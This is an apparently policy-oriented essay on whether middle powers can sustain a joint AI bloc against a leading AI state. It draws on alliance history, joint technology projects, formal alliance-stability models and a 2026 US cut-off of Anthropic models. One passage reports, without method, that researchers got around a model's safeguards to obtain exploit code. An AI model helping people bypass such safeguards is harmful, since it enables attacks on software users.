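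Qatar refused the demands. Turkey sent troops and food, Iran opened its airspace, and Qatar restored full diplomatic relations with Tehran that August. The blockade ended in January 2021, although Qatar had not met the main demands. The Council kept all six members throughout, but three of them had pushed a fourth towards Iran, the state they had formed the Council to resist. This supports Parent's point that the threat must be symmetrically shared. Members have divided even over where to put a shared institution, and the Emirates withdrew from a planned common currency in 2009 after the other members chose Riyadh for its central bank.

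### Unequal gains and modest aims

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda inherited joint services from British rule and reorganised them in 1967 as the East African Community. They shared railways, harbours, an airline and a postal service, which was deeper integration than Europe had at the time. According to Haas's theory, this integration should have deepened further. But factories clustered in Kenya, and the other two governments resented it. The treaty let them tax some Kenyan goods, and a joint development bank had to place 77.5% of its investment in Tanzania and Uganda. Companies still preferred to build in Kenya.

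After Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, refused to meet him, so the council of the three presidents stopped meeting. The airline broke up in early 1977 in a quarrel over debts. Kenya started its own, Tanzania closed the border, and each country kept the aircraft, locomotives and ships in its territory. They did not settle the division of property until 1984. The failure fits Moravcsik's theory, because two members thought they were losing from the arrangement, and Mattli's, because Kenya would not pay enough to change their minds. It also fits the theories of Riker and Parent, because the three countries had no common enemy. Since the case fits all of these theories, it cannot help much in choosing between them.

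Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda refounded the East African Community in 2000 without a joint airline or railway, and it has grown to eight members. Two of them, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have been on opposite sides of a war in eastern Congo despite belonging to the same bloc.

Five governments founded ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, in 1967, when they feared communism and had only just stopped quarrelling among themselves. Its members decide by consensus and promise not to interfere in one another's affairs. Indonesia, by far the largest, has mostly been careful not to dominate the others. No member has ever left, but membership requires very little. In 2012 ASEAN's foreign ministers failed for the first time to agree on a joint statement, because Cambodia, which was close to China, would not accept wording about the South China Sea. In 2025 Thailand and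 Cambodia fought across their border. ASEAN is probably the easiest of these organisations to copy and the least useful model for a bloc that has to confront a leader in AI.

Two of the six unions in the table still exist in their original form, but scholars write about these cases because they are famous, so they may not be representative of all unions. Larger samples give a better idea, though they mix alliances, trade agreements and technical bodies. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted more than 500 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that over a third had ceased to exist. War and other outside shocks were a leading cause. New organisations and those with few members were more likely to succumb, and a middle-power AI bloc would be both new and small.

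Organisations can also survive while achieving little. Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), checked whether international economic organisations were still doing any work. About 52% were functioning, 10% were effectively dead, and 38% were what she called "zombies", which still held meetings but made little progress towards their goals. Neither study gives the odds for an alliance against a dominant power.

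### Airbus, CERN and Galileo

Joint technology projects are closer to what supporters of pooled AI have in mind. They need large sums for many years, and they produce something members can use.

France and West Germany launched Airbus at the end of the 1960s because no European manufacturer could compete alone with the American ones. The British government pulled out in 1969, but a British company kept making the wings, and Britain returned as a partner ten years later. In the mid-1970s Airbus went more than a year without an order. Its governments kept lending, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing. The threat was commercial, so Airbus is better evidence for Moravcsik than for Rosato. Dividing the work among countries also made it costly to leave, because a factory that makes only Airbus wings has no other customer. But it caused delays too. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse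 used different versions of the same design software for the A380, so the wiring didn't fit and the aircraft reached airlines about two years late.

CERN's members pool their money at one site, each paying roughly in proportion to its national income, and scientists publish the results for everyone. Under Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances, this should invite free-riding, since physicists in a country that pays nothing can read the papers too. Members pay anyway, partly because the sums are small and partly because their own scientists want to work on the experiments. Members can leave easily, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983. Austria's science minister announced a withdrawal in May 2009, but researchers protested and the chancellor overruled him within two weeks. Members have never had to decide whom to trust with a weapon, because CERN's founding convention excludes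 military work.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal for anyone with a phone and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for governments and armed forces. Britain had paid about £1.2 billion towards Galileo, and a British firm built the navigation equipment for its satellites. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the EU would not let British companies continue working on the secure parts of the system or give the British government the technical knowledge it wanted. These restrictions followed from rules on non-members that Britain had supported as a member. The British government set aside £92 million to design a replacement and dropped the plan in 2020.

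After Brexit, British workers kept making Airbus wings, but Britain lost access to Galileo's secure service, even though it had helped pay for the system and had done much of the work. Access to that service depends on membership of a political union, whereas Airbus is a company whose products anyone can buy.

### The fighter that three countries could not share

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was to be Europe's largest defence project, at about €100 billion. France and Germany launched it in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. It combined a fighter jet with drones and a "combat cloud", a secure network linking them. According to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* (2026), the original division of labour had the French firm Dassault leading on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the cloud.

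The fighter project ran into trouble because Airbus represented both Germany and Spain. DGAP, a German foreign-policy think tank, writes that Spain's arrival changed the work shares from halves to thirds, so the companies had to renegotiate what they had already settled. Dassault now had to lead development of the fighter with only a third of the work. It demanded control to match that responsibility, while Airbus and the German unions refused a lesser role. The companies also quarrelled over access to each other's designs. The air forces wanted different aircraft as well. France needed one that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, while Germany needed neither capability.

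On 8 June 2026, officials said that President Macron and Chancellor Merz had agreed to scrap the joint aircraft (Rinke and Hepher, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). The partners had by then committed about €3.4 billion and had not built a demonstrator (Julien, *The Death of FCAS*). The plan in June was to continue everything else, including the engine (Janes, 2026). RUSI's *FCAS*, a commentary that the British defence institute published before the collapse, had doubted that a joint engine could survive a split over the fighter. The French engine maker Safran ended its work with Germany's MTU during the summer, and in July Macron confirmed that joint work on the aircraft and the engine had stopped. Cooperation on the combat cloud continues.

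In mid-November 2026 none of the three countries had a settled replacement. Dassault wants to fly a French demonstrator by 2031. Germany has promised a decision by the end of March 2027. It may join the Global Combat Air Programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, or Airbus may develop another aircraft with European partners, perhaps including Sweden. Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace con* (2026) reports that German officials lean towards a new project because the British, Italian and Japanese firms have already divided up the work on their aircraft. Spain is waiting for Germany's decision because the Spanish aircraft industry is part of Airbus. El Balad's *أوروبا تواجه خطر تكرار أخطاء الماضي مع تعثر خطط تطوير المقاتلات المستقبلية*, which relays a report in the Guardian, says a good total for a fighter programme is about 600 aircraft. France has 228 Rafales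 in service, so it would need many export customers to reach that total.

Explanations of the failure differ. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blames the companies and says that the founders spent too much effort on an "ideological superstructure" and too little on contracts. Julien, a French newsletter writer, suspects that Germany and Airbus had prepared their exit while publicly blaming the French. Jean-Pierre Maulny of the French institute IRIS, quoted in SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud* (2026), blames the 2017 decision to split the work equally under French leadership without asking whether this was realistic. He thinks Dassault should have had a larger share of the fighter because it had more experience.

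RUSI also points to bargaining power. When the project began, defence budgets were tight, and Germany wanted French cooperation on a tank to keep its own tank industry alive. By 2026 German defence spending had risen sharply and its tank makers were thriving, so Berlin had less reason to give way on the aircraft. France knew how to build a fighter alone but was short of money. This fits Moravcsik's theory, which predicts that each side will concede less as its alternatives improve. The threat theories explain the case poorly, because a shared danger may lead members to strengthen themselves separately. Growing fear of Russia and pressure from Washington for Europe to arm itself increased Germany's defence budget and made it more willing to go without France.

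### Giving each member its money's worth

International projects usually promise members work in proportion to what they pay. The European Space Agency has the most formal version, known as geographical return. The agency divides a country's share of the contracts by its share of the contributions. A country that pays 20% and gets 15% of the work has a coefficient of 0.75, and the agency then tries to give it more contracts. Ministers can tell their parliaments that the money will be spent at home. The drawback is that the best or cheapest firm may lose a contract because of where it is based, and that engineers have to fit together parts from many places. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended abandoning the rule for this reason.

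The return rule can keep countries without competitive firms in a joint project. Suppose three countries pay equal shares of a fighter that costs €90 billion if the best firms do the work, but a fifth more, €108 billion, if the countries divide the work equally. Suppose also that each euro of contracts is worth 40 cents in jobs and skills to the country that receives it. If the best firms do the work, a country with no competitive firms pays €30 billion and gets no contracts, so it should join only if it thinks the aircraft itself is worth €30 billion. Under the return rule, it pays €36 billion and gets contracts worth €14.4 billion to it, so the aircraft has to be worth only €21.6 billion.

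| Country | Contracts won on merit | Lowest value of the aircraft at which joining pays, on merit | The same, with equal work shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest industry | €60 billion | €6 billion | €21.6 billion |
| Average industry | €30 billion | €18 billion | €21.6 billion |
| No competitive firms | 0 | €30 billion | €21.6 billion |

The rule makes the project more attractive to the country with the weakest industry and much less attractive to the strongest, which is usually the partner the others need most. Dassault made this kind of complaint about FCAS. If dividing the work adds more than two-thirds to the cost, even the weakest country does better when firms compete on merit. Defence economists have a rule of thumb that a project with *n* partners costs √*n* times as much as a national one. Three partners would together spend 73% more than one country would alone, but each would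 pay only 58% of the price of a national project, so collaboration can still be worthwhile. The evidence for this rule of thumb is thin, and it covers every cost of collaboration, including long negotiations and conflicting requirements.

Proportional shares also have to hold when plans change. El Español's *Airbus revela que trabaja con Defensa en un nuevo proyecto de caza* (2026) reports that the head of Airbus in Spain wants any successor to FCAS to give the country at least the weight it had in the Eurofighter, the jet it built with Britain, Germany and Italy. According to RUSI, Germany is unlikely to accept less than an equal share, and if it joined Britain, Italy and Japan in their fighter project, the three could have to reopen agreements they spent years negotiating. A bloc that wants to grow would do well to agree in advance on what a late entrant gets.

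### What carries over to pooled AI

Training a frontier model favours a few large sites, as the Oxford blueprint recognises, so a joint AI developer would have to resemble CERN more than Airbus. Hosting a particle accelerator gives Switzerland and France little power over other members, but a government that hosts the bloc's main data centre could cut its electricity or take it over. When the East African governments fell out, each kept whatever was on its soil. Other members would probably want copies of each finished model on their own territory. Copies would protect them if the host turned hostile, but would also make leaks more likely and let a member leave with the latest model.

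Members of a joint AI project, unlike partners in a fighter jet program, can divide the benefits without dividing the engineering. A member that pays 20% of the cost could receive 20% of the computing time left over from training, or 20% of the use of the finished model, while the best team does the work in one place. This avoids much of the cost of geographical return. But it doesn't give each member a facility in its own country, which many governments seem to want from the EU's gigafactories.

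Military use is harder to handle in a joint AI project than it was at CERN or even in Galileo. CERN could exclude military work, and Galileo's engineers could put the sensitive part on a separate encrypted signal, but a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an intelligence service. Members could keep the most dangerous capabilities in a restricted version, but they would have to agree on who may use it and against whom. Japan and Germany have not yet had to decide this together, and the European army failed over a similar issue.

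How much a member would lose by leaving would depend mostly on the bloc's next model. Since a frontier model loses much of its edge within a year, a member that leaves with a copy soon needs a new one, and the bloc can refuse to supply it, much as the EU refused Britain. This gives members a strong reason to stay as long as the bloc's next model is better than what they could get elsewhere. Germany stopped making concessions to France once it had alternatives, and an AI bloc's members will have alternatives whenever the leader offers to sell to them.

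## A formal model of why alliances shift

*Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2015) proves that if countries ally only for military reasons, almost no pattern of alliances can last. Better leaders would still face this difficulty, even if they avoided the decisions blamed for breaking past unions, such as Nasser taking too much power in Syria or Nyerere refusing to meet Amin. Waltz and Walt studied when states combine against a leading state, whereas Jackson and Nei studied whether any combination would stay together once it had formed.

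### How the model works

In the model, a link between two countries means that they are allies. A link doesn't oblige either of them to fight, but they cannot coordinate military action without one. Each group of countries has a strength, *M*. In the simplest version this is the sum of the members' strengths, though the main result requires only that an extra member never makes a group weaker. If a group *C* attacks a group *C*′, the attackers win when

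*M*(*C*) > γ*M*(*C*′)

The number γ (gamma) measures the advantage of defending. At γ = 1, the stronger side wins. At γ = 1.5, the attackers need more than 1.5 times the defenders' strength to win. Below 1, the attackers have the advantage. The value of γ can differ between pairs of groups to account for oceans, mountains and unequal weapons.

An attacking group consists of one country and some of its allies, who need not be allied with each other. The target fights alongside all its own allies except those who have joined the attack. A country is "vulnerable" if an attacking group could beat it. Jackson and Nei chose these loose rules after looking at 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries. Only 61% of the possible alliances within the attacking sides existed, and 33% within the defending sides. No two fully allied groups of three or more countries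 fought each other in any of these wars.

The model also assumes that countries attack whenever they can win, and that every alliance costs at least a little to maintain. Jackson and Nei call a set of alliances "war-stable" if it meets three conditions:

- No country is vulnerable.
- No two countries could make another country vulnerable by forming a new alliance.
- Every alliance is necessary, in the sense that each partner would become vulnerable without it.

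With three or more countries, no set of alliances meets all three conditions. Suppose A needs its alliance with B because, without B's help, a country J and its allies could beat A. They can't beat A now, so B cannot already be J's ally. If it were, J could bring B into the attack and A would lose B's help. But J and B can form an alliance, after which B changes sides and A is beaten. So A's enemies would gain by recruiting any ally that A needs, and A will drop any ally it doesn't need, to save the cost of keeping the alliance.

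The only exception is a world with no alliances, which is stable if the weakest country alone could hold off the two strongest.

### A leader and four smaller states

Suppose a leader has strength 10 and four bloc members have strength 3 each. The members are all allied with one another, and the leader has no allies. The last two columns give the defenders' strength multiplied by γ, which the attackers' strength has to exceed.

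| Attack | Attackers' strength | Defence at γ = 1 | Defence at γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader against a member | 10 | 12: fails | 18: fails |
| Whole bloc against the leader | 12 | 10: succeeds | 15: fails |
| Leader and one defector against a member | 13 | 9: succeeds | 13.5: fails |
| Leader and two defectors against a member | 16 | 6: succeeds | 9: succeeds |
| Three members against the fourth | 9 | 3: succeeds | 4.5: succeeds |

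At γ = 1, the bloc holds against the leader alone, by 12 to 10, but a single defector would break it. The bloc could also conquer the leader, so the leader has good reason to look for a defector.

At γ = 1.5, the leader is safe from the bloc but can no longer win with only one defector. However, a member that allies with the leader keeps its alliances with the other members and can bring one of them into an attack. Under the model's rules, one new alliance is therefore enough for the leader and two defectors to attack together.

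Three members can also overrun the fourth as long as γ is below 3. This prediction is odd for a bloc such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, since nobody expects three of them to invade the other. The model leaves out trust, shared values and public opinion. Still, milder attacks inside a bloc do happen. In 2017, three of Qatar's partners in the Gulf Cooperation Council cut it off.

The bloc is unstable even without internal attacks. At γ = 1.5, a member with two allies can resist the leader (13.5 against 10), so it does not need a third. Two of the bloc's six alliances can therefore lapse, leaving the members in a ring with two allies each. If the leader then recruits one member and attacks one of that member's allies, the target has only one ally left, and the leader wins by 13 to 9. The two lapsed alliances had protected every member against a defection, but members in the model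 do not keep alliances to guard against future betrayals. Real governments are not so short-sighted, but they do cut spending on dangers that seem remote.

### What trade adds

Jackson and Nei then add trade between linked countries. A country with *d* partners gets *f*(*d*) − *cd*, where *f*(*d*) is the benefit of trading with them and *c* is the cost of maintaining each link. Each extra partner adds less benefit than the one before, so the country's payoff peaks at some number of partners, *d*\*. Countries still attack for spoils, but now weigh their share against the trade they would lose by destroying a partner. A country is "vulnerable despite trade" only if a group could beat it, no member of the group would end up worse off, and at least one would gain.

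A network of alliances is "war and trade stable" if no country is vulnerable in this way, no two countries would both gain by adding a link, and no country would gain by dropping one. Many networks meet this test, and Jackson and Nei's third theorem describes two groups of them, for countries of equal strength that each have *d*\* partners, where *d*\* is at least 2.

Spreading alliances widely can make a network stable. If no two countries have more than *k* allies in common, and *k* is less than *d*\* − 1, the network is stable whenever γ is at least (*d*\* + 1)/(*d*\* − *k* − 1), however large the spoils of war. If each country has ten allies and no two countries share more than two, this condition requires γ to be at least 11/7, or about 1.57. A country's allies find it hard to gang up on it because few of them are allied with one another. A bloc in which every member is allied with every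 other does not meet this condition.

A tight bloc can be stable if its members' trade is worth more to them than the spoils of conquest. An attacker that conquers a trading partner loses the value of one partner, *f*(*d*\*) − *f*(*d*\* − 1) − *c*. At least two attackers have to share the spoils, because no country can beat an equal alone when γ is above 1. If the spoils are no more than twice the value of the lost partner, no country attacks its own partners, and the network is stable when γ is at least (*d*\* + 1)/(*d*\* − 1). With ten partners per country, this threshold is about 1.22.

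The theorem does not cover unequal countries, though Jackson and Nei expect similar results for them. In the example of the leader and the four members, suppose a conquered member yields spoils worth 5 and each member's trade with another is worth 3. Three members that overran the fourth would each gain 1.67 in spoils but lose 3 in trade, so they leave it alone. A single member that helped the leader conquer another would gain 2.5 and lose 3, so it refuses. Each member's third alliance, which it did not need for defence, also survives because the trade is worth more than the alliance costs to maintain.

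But Jackson and Nei leave out payments for changing sides. If the leader offers a member access to the leader's market, worth 4, only on condition that it joins the attack, the member gains 6.5 and loses 3 by joining. Trade therefore holds the bloc together only if the leader cannot offer members enough to make up for the trade they would lose.

### The record before and after 1950

Jackson and Nei found that alliances were few and short-lived before 1950, as their model predicts for a world with little trade, but later became numerous and durable.

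| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
| Alliances still in force five years later | 69.5% (1816–1950) | 94.9% (1950–2003) |
| Wars per pair of countries per year | 0.00059 (1820–1949) | 0.00006 (1950–2000) |
| Wars per country per year | 0.012 (1820–1959) | 0.004 (1960–2000) |

If those survival rates held steady, about 23% of alliances would have lasted twenty years in the earlier period and 81% in the later one. World exports meanwhile rose from 7% of output in 1950 to 25% in 2012.

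Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. A few large treaties account for many of the new alliances. The treaty that founded NATO, for example, gave each of its twelve members eleven allies at once. The number of countries also grew from 75 in 1950 to 192 in 2003, and many of the new pairs of countries are too far apart to fight each other, which lowers the rate of war per pair. That rate fell by nine-tenths, while the rate per country fell by two-thirds.

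The timing of trade growth also fits the theory poorly. Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade* notes that exports reached 12% of world output in 1913, just before the First World War, and did not return to that level until 1973. By then, wars between states had been less frequent for two decades. Jackson and Nei think the number of trading partners matters more than the volume of trade. The average country had about three partners in 1870 and has between 17 and 34 today, depending on the definition.

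Their statistical tests give this only modest support. Among countries from 1950 to 2000, each additional trading partner was associated with about 8% lower odds of war. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and it is no longer significant even at that level when the tests compare different years within the same country, though this also leaves a much smaller sample. Neighbouring countries that traded more with each other fought less. But war reduces trade, so the better test is whether last year's trade predicts this year's war. That result is no longer significant once the calculation accounts for the same pairs of countries appearing year after year.

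The effect may also run from alliances to trade. *Quantifying dynamical spillover in co-evolving multiplex networks* models alliances and trade as two connected networks and finds that two states are considerably more likely to start trading once they have formed an alliance than if the two events were independent. Jackson and Nei acknowledge that their figures do not prove causation, and list higher incomes, new technology and the spread of democracy among the other changes after 1950.

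Later research supports part of their approach. Li, Bradshaw and colleagues (2017), in *A three-degree horizon of peace in the military alliance network*, found less conflict even between states connected only indirectly, up to three steps apart. The model counts only a country's direct allies as defenders, so it may understate the protection a network gives.

Choi (2024), in *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, reached a less encouraging result when he re-examined a study of whether a country hesitates to attack if it trades heavily with its target's military allies. Such trade was associated with fewer militarised disputes, but Choi found no significant effect on war. He suggests that allies who profit from trade with the attacker have a reason to stand aside. Wars are so rare that the test could easily miss a real effect, and the estimate did lean towards less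 war. Even so, Choi's explanation describes a real danger for a bloc whose members all trade with the leader.

### Whether nuclear weapons explain the change

Nuclear weapons arrived just before the long peace began, but Jackson and Nei argue that their proof already covers them, because it holds for any strengths and any values of γ. So a weapon that makes some countries much stronger, or much harder to invade, does not make alliances last. If every country had nuclear weapons, each might be safe alone and need no allies. But only a few countries have them, and alliances have multiplied.

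This is a good argument that nuclear weapons alone do not explain why alliances became so dense, but it does much less to explain why the great powers stopped fighting each other. Fear of retaliation could have kept the United States and the Soviet Union at peace while trade, ideology or a common enemy kept each side's alliances together. The formula for victory also describes only deterrence by denial, so the model can represent punishment only by reducing the spoils. Jackson himself said in an interview (Mooney 2014, *Matthew O. Jackson*) that changes in military technology can help keep arrangements stable.

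### A model in which a balance can last

An older model is more hopeful. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, concluded that a stable balance is possible even when states look after only themselves. They call a system stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. They found that a system can also meet a stricter condition, resource stability, under which wealth and power shift only because some economies grow faster than others. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, reached a similar result with nobody to enforce agreements. They claimed only that at least one abstract world of this kind exists, and compared it to the frictionless planes of physics.

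The two models define stability differently, so they disagree less than they seem to. Jackson and Nei mean that the alliances stay the same (cohesion), while Niou and his co-authors mean that the states survive (independence). States can survive because alliances shift whenever a state is in danger.

The older model also gives states more foresight. In its basic form, a coalition wins if it has more than half of all resources, and a state can survive if it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose without it. The leader and four members in the example have 22 in total, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win. The leader and any one member have 13. The four members have 12, and would lose if any of them left. All five states can therefore survive. If the leader and a defector threaten a member, that member can offer the defector a share of the leader's resources to return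 to the bloc.

The defector has good reason to accept. If it helped the leader conquer a member and they split the spoils equally, the leader would have 11.5, more than everyone else combined, and could then turn on the defector. The states that made separate bargains with Qin in ancient China either missed this danger or thought they could not avoid it. Jackson and Nei have a related doubt about collective security, in which all states promise to punish any aggressor. Citing later work by Niou and Ordeshook, they call it weak because it depends on each tempted state refusing to join an attack and on all the others keeping their promise.

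The difference between the two definitions matters for AI because governments can change military partners in a few weeks, but a joint data centre takes years to build and is hard to divide. Shifting alliances might keep every middle power independent and still be useless for jointly training a frontier model.

### Applying the models to AI

The instability result doesn't require countries' strengths to simply add together, so it holds even though ten national computing centres are worth less than one large one. Other assumptions fit AI less well. Jackson and Nei take each country's strength as given, while AI capability changes within months. At γ = 1.5, the bloc in the example withstands the leader and one defector by only 13.5 to 13. If the leader grew just 5% relative to the members, it could defeat the bloc with one defector. If the leader's strength doubled every nine months, which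 is Epoch AI's estimate for the world's computing capacity, and each member's doubled every ten, the leader would gain that 5% in a little over six months. Members would have to keep reconsidering their alliances, knowing that the others were doing the same.

Nobody knows γ, the advantage of defending, for AI either. One defector fails when γ is 1.5 but succeeds when it is 1.4, and no intelligence agency could measure it that precisely. In cyber conflict, γ probably varies over time, and between countries that get a new model early and those that get it later. Bloc members that disagree about γ will disagree about how many allies they need.

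An advantage for attackers might even make alliances firmer. Jackson and Nei show that lasting military alliances can exist when γ is below 1, meaning attackers have the advantage, if all countries are equally strong and all attackers must be allied with one another. In one of their examples, sixteen countries each belong to two groups of four. If three members of one group attack the fourth, its three allies in the other group can defend it successfully at any γ from 3/4 up to 1. Dropping an ally would leave a country open to attack. But this result depends on a stricter rule for attacks than most wars have followed.

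The model also leaves out pressure short of conquest. A middle power is more likely to be threatened with losing access to an AI system or a supply of chips than with conquest. Members can give in to that kind of threat, so a bloc could lose them even if they were all safe from invasion.

The assumption that trade restrains both sides is the hardest to carry over. In the theorem, partners are equal and lose about the same amount when a link breaks. The American order against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 harmed foreign customers much more than it harmed Washington. Such dependence discourages the buyer from joining a bloc against the leader but does little to discourage the leader from pressuring the buyer. Middle powers trade heavily with one another in other goods, which makes them unlikely to fight among themselves, but in AI their most valuable link is usually with the leader.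 The main exceptions are the chokepoints that some of them hold in the chip supply chain.

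## How a dominant power attracts and divides other states

For most middle powers, the most valuable AI relationship is with the leading state, which can reward them for staying out of a bloc or penalise them for joining one. It can grant access to its models, threaten to withdraw that access, control the supply of chips, make separate offers to a bloc's members, and demand that its partners keep away from its rivals. The United States has used some version of each of these since 2025. China would have most of the same options if it took the lead.

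### Why rewards divide better than threats

The political scientist Timothy Crawford calls attempts to split an opposing coalition "wedge strategies". In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011), he argued that the strategies most likely to work give one opponent something it wants and the others nothing. Threats tend to backfire, because states that face the same threat have a reason to stay together. One of his cases is Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in August 1939, when British and French officers were in Moscow trying to negotiate an alliance. Germany could offer Stalin eastern Poland, which Britain and France had promised to defend.

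Even if a wedge doesn't win the target over, Crawford counts it as a success if the target leaves its alliance and becomes neutral, never joins one, or stays in but does less for its partners. In the earlier example of a leader with strength 10 and four bloc members with strength 3 each, one member sitting out reduces the bloc's strength from 12 to 9, which is less than the leader's.

Crawford's study of Spain in 1940 and 1941 offers a close parallel to dependence on foreign AI. Franco had won the Spanish civil war partly thanks to Hitler and Mussolini, and he considered joining them. But Spain was short of food and fuel, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea routes. Britain let through some wheat and oil, but too little for Spain to build up reserves. Franco stayed out of the war, partly because of this pressure and partly because Hitler refused to promise him French colonies. A government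 that rents a hosted AI model from abroad is in a similar position because it can't store up access for later.

### Control of the hubs

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that one state can come to control much of what others need because economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, as newcomers want to connect where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub, and the laws and agencies needed to exploit it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). After September 2001, the United States obtained records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

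Hosted AI models could give their home government both kinds of power. Anthropic keeps data from customers of its model Fable 5 for 30 days to detect misuse, and it has promised to tell US agencies about significant patterns of misuse. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that a company that must obey American law holds a foreign ministry's requests for a month.

States under this kind of pressure have a reason to build systems that bypass the hub, but doing so is hard. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX in 2019 so that companies could trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

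### The cut-off of June 2026

In early April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The aim was to let them repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls foreign diplomats' frustration that the first participants were all American.

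On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which reposts a press report, names Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and seven EU members among them. ECFR proposed the same states, plus Britain, for its capability club. The leading state's best-known company was offering something valuable to almost every likely member of a middle-power bloc, and each organisation had to qualify separately.

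A week later Anthropic released two products built on one newer model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. An American official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay the release.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both products, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it switched off both products for everyone, including Americans. It said that its other models were not affected, which would mean that foreign organisations that already had Mythos Preview could keep using it. Summaries of the episode often treat the two Mythos models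 as one and so overstate the loss of access.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding. If it is right, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could get this particular capability from a Chinese company instead. Outsiders can't easily judge the government's case because Washington had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

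The government restored access in stages. It first let a set of American organisations resume using Mythos 5, the stronger product, on 26 June. The same day, OpenAI released a preview of its new model only to customers the administration had approved individually, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when Glasswing's foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

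Anthropic and its home government settled the matter between themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick during the talks. Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to its most powerful models, quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. These promises bring the company closer to Washington, which makes the hub easier for the government to use next time.

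Washington did not use the order to demand anything from other governments, so it was not coercion in the usual sense. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) calls it plausible that officials wanted to stop Fable 5 for everybody and used export controls because they were available. Still, foreign governments learned that an American official could end their access on a Friday afternoon without warning. They also learned that the order was a clumsy way to put pressure on them, since it cut off Americans too. A system that verified nationality would remove that drawback and make a threat against one country much more credible.

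### Balancing, alignment or neither

European politicians' reactions to the shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model fit Crawford's argument about shared threats. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission described it as another wake-up call. Semafor reported that European leaders were united in calling for their own frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described alarm well beyond Europe.

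Kerry had seen a similar reaction in 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. Angela Merkel called for a European internet, and the EU's highest court later struck down two successive agreements on sending data to the United States. Yet Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) finds that EU members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies.

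Government spending since June is weak evidence of the shutdown's effect. Kerry counts some 46 countries with public money in about 135 national AI projects, but he wrote less than three weeks after the order, so most of the projects must have started before it. The EU had announced its gigafactories 16 months before the shutdown. Separate national projects are also internal balancing, which does not require a bloc.

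The episode also gave supporters of alignment an argument. The Decoder reports that some European experts want a large joint investment in AI, while others think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A week into the shutdown, AI Frontiers predicted little short-term economic harm to Europe, because other models could do most of the same work and European public services did not yet rely heavily on the American ones. The June shutdown probably made governments more willing to keep a second supplier. They had less reason to take on the cost of a bloc or to trust one patron completely. A longer shutdown would be a harder test if hospitals and ministries had come to depend on one model.

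### Chips and separate offers

Cutting off a country's chip supply takes effect more slowly than cutting off its access to a hosted model, because chips already delivered keep running. But if the world's computing capacity doubles every nine months, a country whose chip imports stop will have its share of that capacity halved in nine months.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and adversaries including China and Russia remained largely shut out. The rule put ten EU members, including France, in the top tier and the other seventeen, including Poland, in the middle one, though all of them shared a single market. It was aimed mainly at China, but it gave France and Poland different interests in any joint European response. The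 Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

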